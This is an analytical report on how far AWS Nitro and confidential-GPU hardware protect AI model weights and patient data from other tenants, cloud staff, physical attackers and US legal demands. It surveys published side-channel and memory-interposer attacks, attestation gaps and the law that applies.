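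The hospital controls the retention setting. AWS says that if the hospital chooses "none", AWS will not write requests or answers to durable storage or share them with the developer, and Bedrock will reject requests to any model that requires retention. New accounts start with "inherit", which leaves the choice to a broader setting, so the hospital should set "none" explicitly. InfoQ (2026) describes a rule that blocks every other setting across an organisation, with exceptions for approved accounts. It also warns that tools set up to monitor ordinary Bedrock activity will miss a change to the retention setting unless the customer adds Mantle's events as a separate source.

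## What published attacks show about Nitro and hardware TEEs

In 2025 an Amsterdam team rented servers from AWS and Google and tried to read the memory of other virtual machines. The team recovered a secret key on Google's cloud, but only the hypervisor's own data on AWS. Other researchers have shown that someone who can open a server and attach a cheap circuit board can defeat the Intel and AMD protections that confidential GPUs depend on. Nobody appears to have published a physical test of a Nitro server, so Nitro's better record may partly reflect how little of it outsiders can examine.

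### An attack from another customer's virtual machine

L1TF Reloaded, the attack on the two clouds, comes from VUSec, a security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. It builds on L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a flaw researchers found in Intel processors in 2018. To save time, processors predict which instructions come next and start on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it loaded stays briefly in a small, fast memory called a cache. On affected processors, a virtual machine can infer the contents of its core's cache, including data that belongs to someone else.

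Cloud providers responded by clearing the cache at certain moments and never running two customers on one core at the same time. According to AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018), every EC2 host had new protections by August 16 of that year. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that fixed-performance instances get dedicated processors and memory, and that this separation "rules out" leaks that depend on tenants sharing them.

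The hypervisor, however, runs on the same cores as customers' virtual machines. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes a common pattern in hypervisor code that a virtual machine can exploit to bring data into the cache. The pattern is harmless by itself, and L1TF also appeared harmless after the 2018 mitigations, but combining the two lets an attacker read any memory for which the hypervisor has an address.

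The researchers rented whole servers from the AWS and Google production fleets so that no other customer's data was at risk. Both companies confirmed that these servers use the same hardware and software as shared ones. The researchers had permission but no inside information, and they set up their own "victim" virtual machines running a web server.

| | Google Cloud N1 | AWS C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Intel Skylake | Intel Skylake |
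| Reading speed | About 1 byte per second | About 1 byte per second |
| Bytes read correctly at that speed | About 50% | About 95% |
| Read the hypervisor's data | Yes | Yes |
| Detected other virtual machines | Yes | Yes |
| Read another virtual machine's memory | Yes, including the web server's private key | No |

On Google's servers, the attack recovered the whole key in 25 of 28 runs, and the successful runs took 14.2 hours on average. When the team added heavy workloads to imitate a busy server, all 10 runs succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average.

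At one byte per second, copying the company's 140 GB of weights would take about 4,400 years. But the data key that decrypts the weights might be only 32 bytes, so an attacker who had located it could read it in about half a minute, though they would still need the encrypted file. This kind of attack therefore threatens keys and short prompts much more than the weights, which is a good reason for the company's loader to erase the data key once the model is running.

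*Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025), sent to Google and AWS in May 2025, reported a direct risk to customer data on Google's cloud. For AWS, it reported weakened system security "without direct risk to customer data". Google paid a bounty of more than $150,000, the largest in its cloud programme's history. Both companies patched the hypervisor code.

In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi says that Nitro customers' data "is not at risk" and that they do not need to take any action. The test results support that, although AWS noted that it had sponsored part of the research, according to CyberScoop.

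Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during several months of work. NCC Group reported good results from AWS's monitoring in 2023, but that monitoring checks for misuse of administrative commands, which L1TF Reloaded doesn't use.

### How AWS hides customers' memory from the hypervisor

AWS credits its result to the Nitro Hypervisor keeping instances' memory out of its own address space, a feature mentioned in the AWS white paper. An ordinary Linux-based hypervisor has a "direct map", a range of addresses covering all the server's physical memory. Every page of a customer's memory therefore has two addresses, one inside the customer's virtual machine and one in the hypervisor.

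Suppose that the company's patient records are in real page 93, and that real page 12 holds the hypervisor's list of virtual machines:

| Real page | Contents | Has an address in an ordinary hypervisor? | Has an address in the Nitro Hypervisor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | List of virtual machines | Yes | Yes |
| 93 | Patient records | Yes | No |

Even if an ordinary hypervisor's code never needs to read a particular page of memory, the processor can load that page while executing speculatively on a wrong prediction, because the page has an address. On Nitro, the hypervisor has no address for the page, so its data can't reach the cache this way. Encrypting main memory would not prevent this, because the processor decrypts data before caching it.

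The defence works without knowing which processor flaw an attacker will use. Kalyazin, an AWS engineer who proposed a similar feature for standard Linux in 2024, wrote that it protects against a large class of such attacks, including ones nobody has discovered yet. L1TF Reloaded is a good example, since AWS had installed the defence before the team arrived. Google has since added a different version, called Address Space Isolation, to its affected servers. With it, the hypervisor normally uses a restricted set of addresses and switches to the full set only to handle sensitive data.

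It is less clear how much memory AWS hides. Hertogh and colleagues confirmed that customers' memory was missing from the direct map and that the hypervisor did not save customers' register contents in the usual place. They did not check everywhere else customer data might end up, such as the buffers that carry data to and from devices. Their disclosure report describes one record about a victim's virtual machine that was missing from the direct map but still readable at another address. The record contained no customer data, but it shows that removing a page from the direct map may not remove every route to it. Hertogh and colleagues asked Amazon to publish the details, "as their security hinges on such details".

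The hypervisor also has to keep addresses for its own data. An attacker can still read that data, which could help them exploit a separate bug.

The test covered one AWS instance type, with no GPU. The team estimated that four of the ten Intel-based general-purpose types AWS offered might use affected processors. The flaw does not affect newer Intel chips such as those in AWS's G7e GPU instances, but related flaws keep appearing on newer Intel and AMD chips. The company's eight-GPU instance probably shares its server with few other tenants, so a smaller instance that handles keys or patient records is likely to be more exposed to them.

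### Attacks on a server's memory modules

An attacker with physical access can put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. Memory encryption is meant to make this useless by sending only ciphertext over the wires. But TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX (an older Intel TEE that protects part of a program) have to encrypt a lot of memory quickly, and their designers left out two safeguards.

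One missing safeguard is variation in the ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that, under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a memory location can hold only "yes" or "no", someone who has learned to recognise the two ciphertexts can read it without the key. The other missing safeguard is freshness, because the processor can decrypt what it finds in memory but cannot check whether it is the latest version. Intel's consumer version of SGX changed its encryption with every write and resisted attacks of this kind. The server designs would need new hardware to do the same.

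Four published attacks exploit these gaps:

| Attack | Targets | Memory | Equipment cost | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX, SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Broke SEV-SNP attestation on fully patched servers |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated servers |
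| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Produced a valid TDX report with a false measurement |

A group led by KU Leuven developed Battering RAM, which SecurityWeek reports gave the researchers access to plaintext in SGX-protected memory. The WireTap device only monitors memory traffic. Its builders used second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Both attacks require DDR4, an older type of memory, so newer servers were initially unaffected.

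The TEE.fail attack also works on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected Intel chips as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. The processors NVIDIA supports for confidential GPUs include fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6.

TEE.fail is also the attack shown to affect confidential GPUs. The researchers used stolen attestation keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode and run AI workloads without TEE protection (The Hacker News, 2025). The company's key service releases the key for the weights only if the processor's report shows a protected virtual machine. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could sign such a report for an unprotected one, and the service would then send the key for the weights to a machine whose owner can read the weights. None of the four attacks reads the GPU's own memory, which sits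 inside the chip's package.

DDRop makes some writes to memory disappear, so that the processor goes on using old data. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used it against TDX in two ways:

- **Reading a victim's memory.** They switched another virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plain text and restored the original settings, leaving the victim's attestation status unchanged. This worked only in TDX's default integrity mode, not in its stronger optional one.
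- **Forging an attestation report.** They started a virtual machine with software of their own choice and gave it the measurement of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report. This works in both modes, and it means that an attacker doesn't need to steal a signing key.

A forged TDX report would probably work against the company's key service as well as a stolen key would. DDRop is also more practical than TEE.fail. TEE.fail's device had to slow the memory down, which might reveal the attack, whereas The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop runs at full speed.

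DDRop's attacker needs brief physical access to the server and control of its software. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the same combination for TEE.fail, where the attack takes about three minutes. An outside burglar would struggle to meet both conditions, but a cloud operator could easily do so. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that attackers could gain access through data-centre insiders, supply-chain tampering or government compulsion. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres make physical access harder, but this offers little reassurance to a customer who distrusts the operator, because the guards work for the operator.

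### Whether vendors accept physical attacks as their problem

The Confidential Computing Consortium expects TEEs to withstand someone who taps a server's wires. The companies that make the processors promise less.

**AMD** excludes physical attacks from SEV-SNP's threat model, the list of attacks the product is meant to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) cites this exclusion as the reason it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to the Battering RAM group. AMD sometimes makes exceptions. In December 2025, it released firmware updates for another flaw that requires physical access, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes those updates as extra protection beyond the threat model.

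Intel likewise kept physical interposers out of scope after TEE.fail. NVIDIA's own documents are inconsistent about whether physical attacks are in scope, though CyberInsider reports that it acknowledged the TEE.fail findings, as Intel and AMD did.

AWS does not seem to have published a response to any of the four attacks. In its 2026 slides on Nitro, AWS says the Nitro Security Chip protects against "physical attacks" as well as unauthorised firmware. Nothing in the white paper suggests that the chip would detect a board between the processor and its memory, and in that paper AWS relies on data-centre security to keep such a board out.

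Schneier on Security objects that secure enclaves exist to resist physical access. The objection is fair for a customer who bought a TEE to avoid trusting the cloud operator, because the operator has physical access to the servers. Physical attacks matter much less to a customer who mainly fears remote intruders or other tenants.

### Attacks that use only the host's software

A malicious operator may not need an interposer to attack a confidential virtual machine. Several attacks published in 2026 work from the software beneath the virtual machine, which is the threat that TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to stop.

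*Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor can read and change the memory of a machine protected by SEV-SNP, or forge its attestation reports. The attack interferes with how AMD's chip sets up its memory protection. *SKYFALL*, released in November 2026, recovers data from SEV-SNP machines through traces left in the processor's cache. It exploits a flaw related to earlier AMD vulnerabilities whose fixes were incomplete.

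Researchers showed that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from an Intel TDX machine by watching how it uses memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that programs inside the machine can prevent this by following Intel's guidance on side channels. That leaves the work to the customer, and a company that runs a large model on someone else's serving software may have trouble checking every part of it.

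*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) is the most relevant of these results for AWS customers, because AWS offers SEV-SNP only on instances with AMD's Milan processors. The paper describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which these processors derive their attestation keys. Someone with that secret could presumably sign a report showing fully updated firmware, whatever the server was really running. Milan also uses DDR4 memory, so Battering RAM could work against those instances too.

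These attacks require control of software that EC2 customers cannot access, so they don't make SEV-SNP instances on AWS less safe from other tenants. But they weaken the reason for choosing SEV-SNP on AWS, which was to avoid relying on AWS's assurances.

An ordinary Nitro instance would offer less protection against the same adversary, because a malicious Nitro Hypervisor can read a customer's memory without exploiting a processor flaw. With a flawed TEE, the operator must still find and use an exploit, and the manufacturer may later patch the flaw.

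### What outsiders have been able to test

As of December 5, 2026, the public evidence on each type of attacker looks like this:

| Attacker | Ordinary Nitro instance | Confidential GPU with TDX or SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | Resisted L1TF Reloaded on a C5; no published test on a GPU instance | L1TF Reloaded did not target confidential machines |
| Cloud staff using maintenance tools | AWS's assertion, supported by NCC Group's design review | Outside tests support the barrier; the known software attacks need deeper control of the host |
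| A malicious hypervisor | No barrier in the design | Tested repeatedly, with successful attacks on both TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Someone with an interposer on main memory | AWS's assertion; no published test | Attacks succeeded on both TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Someone probing the GPU's own memory | No published test | No published test; Gu and colleagues expect probing to be difficult |

The table lists more failures for hardware TEEs, but researchers can buy TDX servers and H100s and take them apart, even if they damage some. Gu and colleagues could scan an H100's registers as the host because they had this control over the hardware. AWS does not sell Nitro servers, and a customer who damaged one in a data centre would be committing a crime.

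VUSec developed L1TF Reloaded on its own server, which ran a standard Linux hypervisor that anyone can inspect. The attack was harder on AWS, where the team had to guess how Amazon's hypervisor differed and check each guess through a channel that leaked one byte per second. The team could make these guesses because Nitro's hypervisor is related to the standard one, whereas there is no similar public software to use as a guide to the Nitro Cards.

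It is hard to predict without a test how well a Nitro server would resist an interposer. Some older GPU instances may not encrypt main memory at all, so an interposer could read weights or prompts directly. Newer servers that encrypt memory share a weakness with TDX and SEV-SNP if identical data produces identical ciphertext. But DDRop and TEE.fail both require control of the host's software, and an AWS technician has no login on a Nitro host. A Nitro server with encrypted memory might therefore be harder for a technician acting alone to attack than a conventional server.

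AWS could settle much of this by lending servers to an independent laboratory and letting it publish its findings. The laboratory could build on the board designs, firmware and attack code that the DDRop team has released. AWS already cooperated with VUSec on the software side by giving permission, supplying free cloud credits and reproducing the results itself.

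## Whether Nitro still requires trusting AWS

A customer who runs an AI model on Nitro still has to trust AWS as a company. Nitro makes it hard for any single employee to read the model's weights, but AWS designs, runs and vouches for every part of that protection. AWS does not really dispute this, but replies that all confidential computing requires trusting somebody and that it has given customers good reasons to trust it. This is partly right, because other clouds keep more control over their confidential machines than customers may expect. But an operator whose confidential machines rely on another company's chip would have to break that chip to reach the weights, an obstacle AWS does not face with Nitro.

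### The single-vendor argument

The critics' case has six steps:

1. AWS designs the Nitro Cards and the Security Chip, and it writes and signs the firmware and hypervisor on each server.
2. AWS owns the servers, guards the buildings and decides when to install updates.
3. AWS's hypervisor signs the evidence about each instance, under AWS's own root certificate.
4. AWS also runs KMS, which usually checks that evidence.
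5. If AWS installed a hypervisor that copied customers' memory, it could go on issuing valid evidence, and every check open to a customer would still pass.
6. Nitro therefore restricts AWS's employees, but not AWS acting as a company.

The first four steps come from AWS's own documents. The fifth follows because AWS signs the hypervisor, and the attestation document contains no measurement of it. The remaining questions are how likely AWS is to act against a customer and whether any competing design would prevent that.

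Academic researchers tend to rule out Nitro because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider. In *SoK*, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) compared confidential virtual machines at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. They left out Nitro Enclaves for this reason, since their model assumes that customers trust only the hardware vendor. Several of them work for Deutsche Telekom MMS, whose parent company sells cloud services, and others work at universities and a research institute.

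*Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) makes the same objection to NitroTPM and to Google's and Microsoft's equivalents. All three rely on the cloud provider to guarantee their security, which confidential computing is supposed to make unnecessary. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on AI safety audits in which both sides have secrets to protect, states the underlying assumption that the secret keys in the hardware must stay unknown to everyone else, "especially the cloud provider". On Nitro, however, AWS controls the root key.

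Trail of Bits likewise tells enclave developers that they have to assume the hypervisor "behaves correctly and not maliciously".

Profian's *What is Confidential Computing?* (2022) argues most bluntly that whoever checks attestation must have no connection to the cloud provider, since a connected party could easily approve a fake environment. Profian had a commercial interest in this claim because it sold an independent attestation service, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

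### Whether Nitro counts as confidential computing

Profian also says that Nitro Enclaves do not meet the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, because they give too little protection from the system's operators. But Trail of Bits classes enclaves as TEEs, similar to Intel's SGX, and Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* lists them as a form of confidential computing. The consortium will not settle the matter, since its technical analysis says it does not evaluate particular vendors' products.

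AWS has changed how it uses the term "confidential computing". An analyst at the Futurum Group, whom AWS had briefed, wrote in an early note on enclaves that AWS had not adopted the term in marketing them. Some rivals were then using it to promise that customers could trust the cloud less and a chip maker more. AWS later published its own definition, and it now says its confidential computing "is always on" for every Nitro instance.

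That last claim does not fit the consortium's definition, which requires an *attested* TEE. An ordinary Nitro instance gives the customer no evidence to check. Enclaves and attested instances have a better case:

| Text from the consortium | For Nitro | Against Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| The TEE must be "hardware-based" | The chain of boot checks starts in AWS's chips | A hypervisor, which is software, enforces the isolation |
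| Unauthorised parties "could include" the service provider and the hardware's owner | "Could" leaves room for other arrangements | A stated benefit is removing service providers from the list of trusted parties |
| Evidence should come from hardware that a manufacturer can vouch for | AWS is the manufacturer | The manufacturer is also the party the customer wants to check |
| Projects may adopt "differing trust models" towards the host's operator | AWS's model is one of these | The stated goal is to make attacks by the operator unattractive |

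Enclaves probably meet the wording of the definition but not its main purpose. AWS says an enclave has the same protection from the cloud operator as a normal instance.

According to Eisoldt and colleagues, gematik, a German certification body for digital health, requires TEEs for uses that include electronic patient records. It also requires "provider exclusion", meaning that technical barriers must keep the infrastructure provider from accessing cryptographic keys or profiling users. A German hospital subject to those rules would need gematik's view on whether a barrier built by AWS can exclude AWS, and could not rely on AWS's use of the phrase "confidential computing".

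### What a separate chip maker adds

Wilson's general answer to the critics is that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust", which is true of every design in use. Customers of Intel's TDX trust Intel to have built the chip honestly and kept its signing keys safe. Eisoldt and colleagues assume that the TEE's hardware and firmware work correctly, and the consortium puts attacks during chip manufacture out of scope.

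However, Intel normally has no access to a server in a Google data centre. A dishonest Intel engineer could weaken a chip, but would still need some way to get at the machine. Google has the machine, but it has to get past Intel's encryption. With Nitro, one company has both the access and the power to change the protection. The difference can be written as a rough formula:

P(leak) = P(operator turns hostile) × P(operator can defeat the barrier)

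Even a flawed TEE reduces the risk from a hostile cloud operator, as long as the operator is not certain to break it. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has a 1% chance of turning hostile to a customer in a given year. On Nitro, a hostile AWS would almost certainly be able to compromise the customer's workload, because it can sign a new hypervisor, so the yearly risk is about 1%. If a hostile operator had a 30% chance of defeating TDX, the risk would fall to 0.3%.

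Under the same formula, separation stops helping if the operator is nearly certain to succeed in attacking the chip, or if someone can pressure the chip maker and the operator together. An operator with time, money and its own laboratory might be that likely to succeed, given the published physical attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP. A government might be able to pressure both companies.

Separating the chip maker from the cloud provider can both introduce accidental flaws and help people find them. A confidential GPU adds firmware from NVIDIA and from Intel or AMD, and a flaw in any of it could expose data. But many firms buy the same chips, so more people look for flaws. Google's engineers reviewed TDX before its general release and reported ten security problems, which Intel fixed. Nitro has no comparable outside buyer with a strong reason to examine it closely.

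Wilson's slides also list design principles for trustworthy systems, including "distributed privilege", meaning that no party should be able to carry out a sensitive action alone. AWS applies this principle among its employees, who cannot release firmware without colleagues' approval. The critics are asking for the principle to apply between companies as well.

### How much separation other clouds offer

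AWS could fairly reply that its rivals don't deliver the separation they advertise. Eisoldt and colleagues found that customers of all three big clouds still had to trust the provider, even on AMD or Intel chips. The table gives their findings from March 2025, and some details may have changed since. The findings are relevant to confidential GPUs because the same kinds of virtual machine form the CPU half of those systems.

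| Service | Signs the hardware report | What the customer takes on the provider's word |
|---|---|---|
| Azure with SEV-SNP | AMD's chip | A closed-source layer beneath the operating system, the boot firmware and the virtual TPM |
| Google Cloud with SEV-SNP | AMD's chip | Closed-source boot firmware, and an operating system that the report does not measure |
| Google Cloud with TDX | Intel's chip | Closed-source boot firmware, which also records the later measurements |
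| AWS with SEV-SNP | AMD's chip | An operating system image that an AWS tool alters before launch and the report does not measure |

Azure also saved the hardware report at startup and gave customers that copy, so they could not add a fresh challenge to it. Microsoft's optional service for checking reports ran inside an Intel TEE and could prove which program it was running, but customers had to trust Microsoft to tell them the correct measurement. Customers can avoid this by checking reports with their own software, and open-source tools were enough to do so on Google Cloud and AWS.

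Eisoldt and colleagues go too far in concluding that, strictly speaking, these gaps make the services "superfluous". If Google secretly gave one customer different boot firmware, the measurement in that customer's report should change. The customer might not know what the new code did, but would see that the measurement did not match Google's published value or what other customers received. If AWS gave one customer a different Nitro Hypervisor, no value in the attestation document would change.

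It is harder to avoid trusting AWS with physical custody of the machines than to avoid trusting its attestation service. *Proof of Cloud* treats the provider as untrusted when it runs the software, but assumes that, as the hardware's owner, it will not tamper with the machines. A customer with a confidential GPU relies on much the same assumption, because an operator with an interposer may be able to defeat the CPU's protection.

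Still, a physical attack requires someone to visit a particular server with the necessary equipment, whereas AWS could in principle send an altered hypervisor to thousands of servers over its network. This difference is modest for a company with valuable weights on one server, but it matters more to someone worried about secret access to many customers at once.

### Whether contract, audit and proof justify the trust

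Wilson warns that claims without assurance are "veneer security", and he offers the service terms, the NCC Group review and the proof of the Nitro Isolation Engine as support for AWS's claims. He also quotes a well-known critic of AWS who says the company takes security "deadly seriously".

The contract gives AWS a legal reason to keep its promise, the review makes a careless design less likely, and the proof makes certain bugs less likely. But none of them lets a customer see which hypervisor is running today, so they protect customers least against deliberate action by AWS.

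AWS's commercial interest is probably the best protection against AWS deciding to read a customer's model. If customers learned that AWS had read one company's model, many would leave, and AWS would lose far more than the model was worth to it. This seems a good reason not to expect AWS to steal weights for profit. It is a weaker reason when the customer competes with Amazon's own AI business, and it is little help in predicting what AWS would do under a court order.

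### What the law lets the US government demand

Suppose a US prosecutor wants one patient's records from a Munich hospital that uses the company's summarising service on AWS. The main law is the Stored Communications Act, as amended by the CLOUD Act in 2018. It lets US authorities demand data from a service provider under US jurisdiction, wherever the data is stored (EDPB and EDPS, 2019). These two EU data protection bodies also noted that such demands are likely to bypass the treaty under which the EU and the United States normally help with each other's investigations.

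The law limits the prosecutor's access. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* says that US law enforcement needs a warrant to compel a provider to hand over content, and that a judge must find probable cause. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should first approach the business that owns the data, unless there are special circumstances. AWS promises to redirect requests to the customer where it can and to challenge those that are too broad. The Act itself gives a German hospital less help, because providers can use its special procedure for conflicts with foreign law only where the other country has an agreement with the United States. According to datenrecht, a Swiss site on data law, only the United Kingdom and Australia have one.

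AWS adds that it can answer a request only "where we have the technical ability to do so". What it could hand over therefore depends on where the records are:

| Where the records are | What AWS could produce |
|---|---|
| On a disk encrypted with keys that AWS owns and manages | Readable records; Uptime Institute says such standard encryption falls under the CLOUD Act |
| On a disk encrypted under the customer's own KMS key | Ciphertext, if AWS is right that the key is inaccessible to it |
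| In the memory of a running Nitro instance | Nothing, if AWS has described its system correctly |
| In a file encrypted with a key that the hospital keeps elsewhere | Ciphertext only |

AWS says it has disclosed no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began reporting the figure in 2020. The figure leaves out content stored inside the United States, so it offers less reassurance to a hospital in Ohio than to the one in Munich.

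#### Intelligence orders

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is also a concern, because it lets the government collect the communications of non-Americans outside the United States without a warrant for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the section lapsed on June 12, 2026, but that providers must still hand over data under a one-year certification that a special court approved in March. According to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), no court has tested the theory that collection can continue this way. As of November, Congress had not settled whether to renew the section.

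AWS's lack of access to data would not exempt it from Section 702. In 2022 a data centre company persuaded the court that it was not the kind of provider the law covered. According to datenrecht, Congress responded in 2024 by extending the definition to almost any service provider with access to *equipment* that carries or stores communications. AWS plainly has such access. It is less clear what the government could obtain from a Nitro server, or whether model weights would count as communications.

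#### Whether a provider may lock itself out

Lawyers disagree about how far technical barriers help. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, by the law firm CMS, treats them as a useful way to reduce the risk. A University of Cologne legal opinion, written for Germany's interior ministry and made public in December 2025, casts doubt on whether a provider can escape its duties by locking itself out of its own servers. US procedure requires parties to preserve relevant evidence, so a provider that cannot do so might face fines or prosecution. heise online reported the opinion's wider conclusion under the headline *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*.

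The Cologne argument deserves some caution because the opinion cites no case in which a court punished a cloud provider for a design like Nitro's. For years, American companies have openly sold messaging services whose messages they cannot read, and courts have not treated this as destroying evidence. Still, the opinion identifies a real uncertainty for a company with as much control over its own hardware as AWS has.

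### Whether AWS could have to sign altered firmware

No public ruling settles whether a US court could order AWS to build a hypervisor that reads a customer's memory. AWS says the CLOUD Act creates no new power to make providers decrypt communications, but this does not rule out a government demand under another law.

The closest precedent is a 2016 case in which a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided the question. In a separate case that year, a judge in New York denied a similar request. FISA orders could be a stronger tool, since Section 702 lets the government demand "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for collection. It is unclear whether "assistance" includes writing and signing new firmware, and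 any ruling on this might be secret.

There is no public evidence that AWS has received such an order. If it did receive one, its engineers would have to write the code, pass it through AWS's reviews and signing system, and send it to the right server without alerting colleagues who didn't know about the order. AWS would probably fight the order in court, and a leak would be very damaging. These obstacles are substantial, but they are all inside AWS, and customers could not detect the change from their side.

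For a confidential GPU on Azure or Google Cloud, the same government would have to make the operator attack the chip, or also get help from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. All of these companies are American, so US courts could reach them all. Separation works better when the operator and the chipmakers are in different countries. If a European cloud company ran confidential GPUs, a US court could order NVIDIA to sign altered firmware, but NVIDIA would not have the server. The European operator would still be subject to its own government.

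### What the European Sovereign Cloud changes

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. It is separate from AWS's other regions, and staff who live in the EU run it. In Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), which AWS sponsored, its chief technologist Mustafa Isik describes two aims, which are control over where data is and who can access it, and operational independence, including the ability to keep running through disruption.

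This reduces some of the risks. An AWS technician in Virginia should have no role in running the hospital's server, and a political dispute that cut transatlantic links should not shut it down. But Amazon.com owns the European Sovereign Cloud outright, whereas independent Chinese companies operate AWS's regions in China (InfoQ, 2026). An engineer quoted by InfoQ said that US law can still apply to a US-owned provider wherever its infrastructure is. The Cologne opinion concludes that control over data matters more than its location, and that US courts could order an American parent company to produce data from its German subsidiary.

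The European staff could help if the US government demanded altered firmware, but only if they can refuse to install it. InfoQ raises the possibility that code written in the United States contains a means of remote access. AWS has said that authorised staff in Europe can use a copy of the source code needed to maintain the service, which would help them keep it running if they lost contact with the parent company. But AWS does not appear to have said publicly whether these staff examine each Nitro update, hold their own signing key, or can block a release. A hospital choosing the service for its independence should ask for the answers in writing.

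Customers can get Nitro's restrictions and the contractual promise without using the European service. AWS's *European Digital Sovereignty FAQs* say that section 96 of the service terms applies to anyone who uses AWS. For a European hospital, the main benefits of the European service are local staff and resilience. It offers less protection from US legal demands than the word "sovereign" suggests.

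### What would reduce the trust needed

The company can already manage its encryption keys outside AWS's cloud, using a KMS feature called External Key Store. KMS then needs the company's own key device each time it decrypts a data key. This gives the company a record of requests that AWS cannot edit, and lets it refuse new ones.

This protects stored weights much better than running ones. If the company disconnected its device an hour after the model started, the weights would still be in the server's memory. KMS also still handles the data key on its way to the instance, although AWS says its operators have no access to customer data in KMS either. To avoid KMS, the company could run its own key service elsewhere and check the attestation document there, but it would still rely on AWS's signature.

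**Reproducible builds.** AWS could let outsiders compile the hypervisor themselves and confirm that they get the same file. It already does this for the boot firmware on its SEV-SNP instances. Eisoldt and colleagues found that this firmware was open source and that customers could reproduce the measurement in AMD's report, which neither Azure nor Google allowed for their boot firmware. AWS has not done the same for the software that protects GPU instances.

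AWS could add the hash of every Nitro release to a public log that nobody can edit without detection, and let outside organisations keep copies. Each attestation document would include the hash of the running hypervisor, and a hospital's software would send records only if that hash was in the log. A special version for one customer would either appear in the log or fail the check. The check would need little computation if the log stored the hashes in a tree, because proving that one release is among *n* entries would take about log₂(*n*) hashes, or 20 for a million releases.

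Apple promised something like this for Private Cloud Compute, the AI service it announced in 2024. Like AWS, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, but it said it would publicly log every production release and that users' devices would refuse to send data to servers running unlogged software. It also said that an outside observer would monitor the certification of each server's keys. A single vendor can therefore give customers much more to check than AWS does.

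A log would not stop AWS from putting the approved hash in a false attestation document. To prevent that, the measurement would have to come from hardware that AWS could not reprogram, and outside witnesses would have to observe how the hardware's keys were made. The hospital's software would also have to repeat the check often, because AWS can replace the hypervisor after the first check.

AWS Outposts puts Nitro-based hardware in a customer's own building, so the customer can control who touches the server. AWS still writes the firmware and manages the system remotely, and the customer would need to check whether Outposts offers GPUs large enough for its model. In AWS's regular data centres, an outside firm with the power to block updates would provide more separation from AWS than local staff employed by an Amazon subsidiary.

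**Attestation from another manufacturer** would most reduce the need to trust AWS, but only AWS can provide it, by offering GPU instances with TDX or SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential mode. The Futurum Group's analyst wrote that AWS could build these processor features into enclaves without changing customers' programs. A virtual TPM could also run in its own protected machine, as *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* proposes, so that its security wouldn't depend on the cloud provider's hypervisor.

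AWS could do this without giving up Nitro, and the two designs would cover some of each other's weaknesses. Nitro keeps technicians from getting the control over host software that DDRop and TEE.fail require, while the processor's encryption would keep an AWS-signed hypervisor from reading the weights directly. AWS could still attack such a machine, but it would have to break another company's protection.
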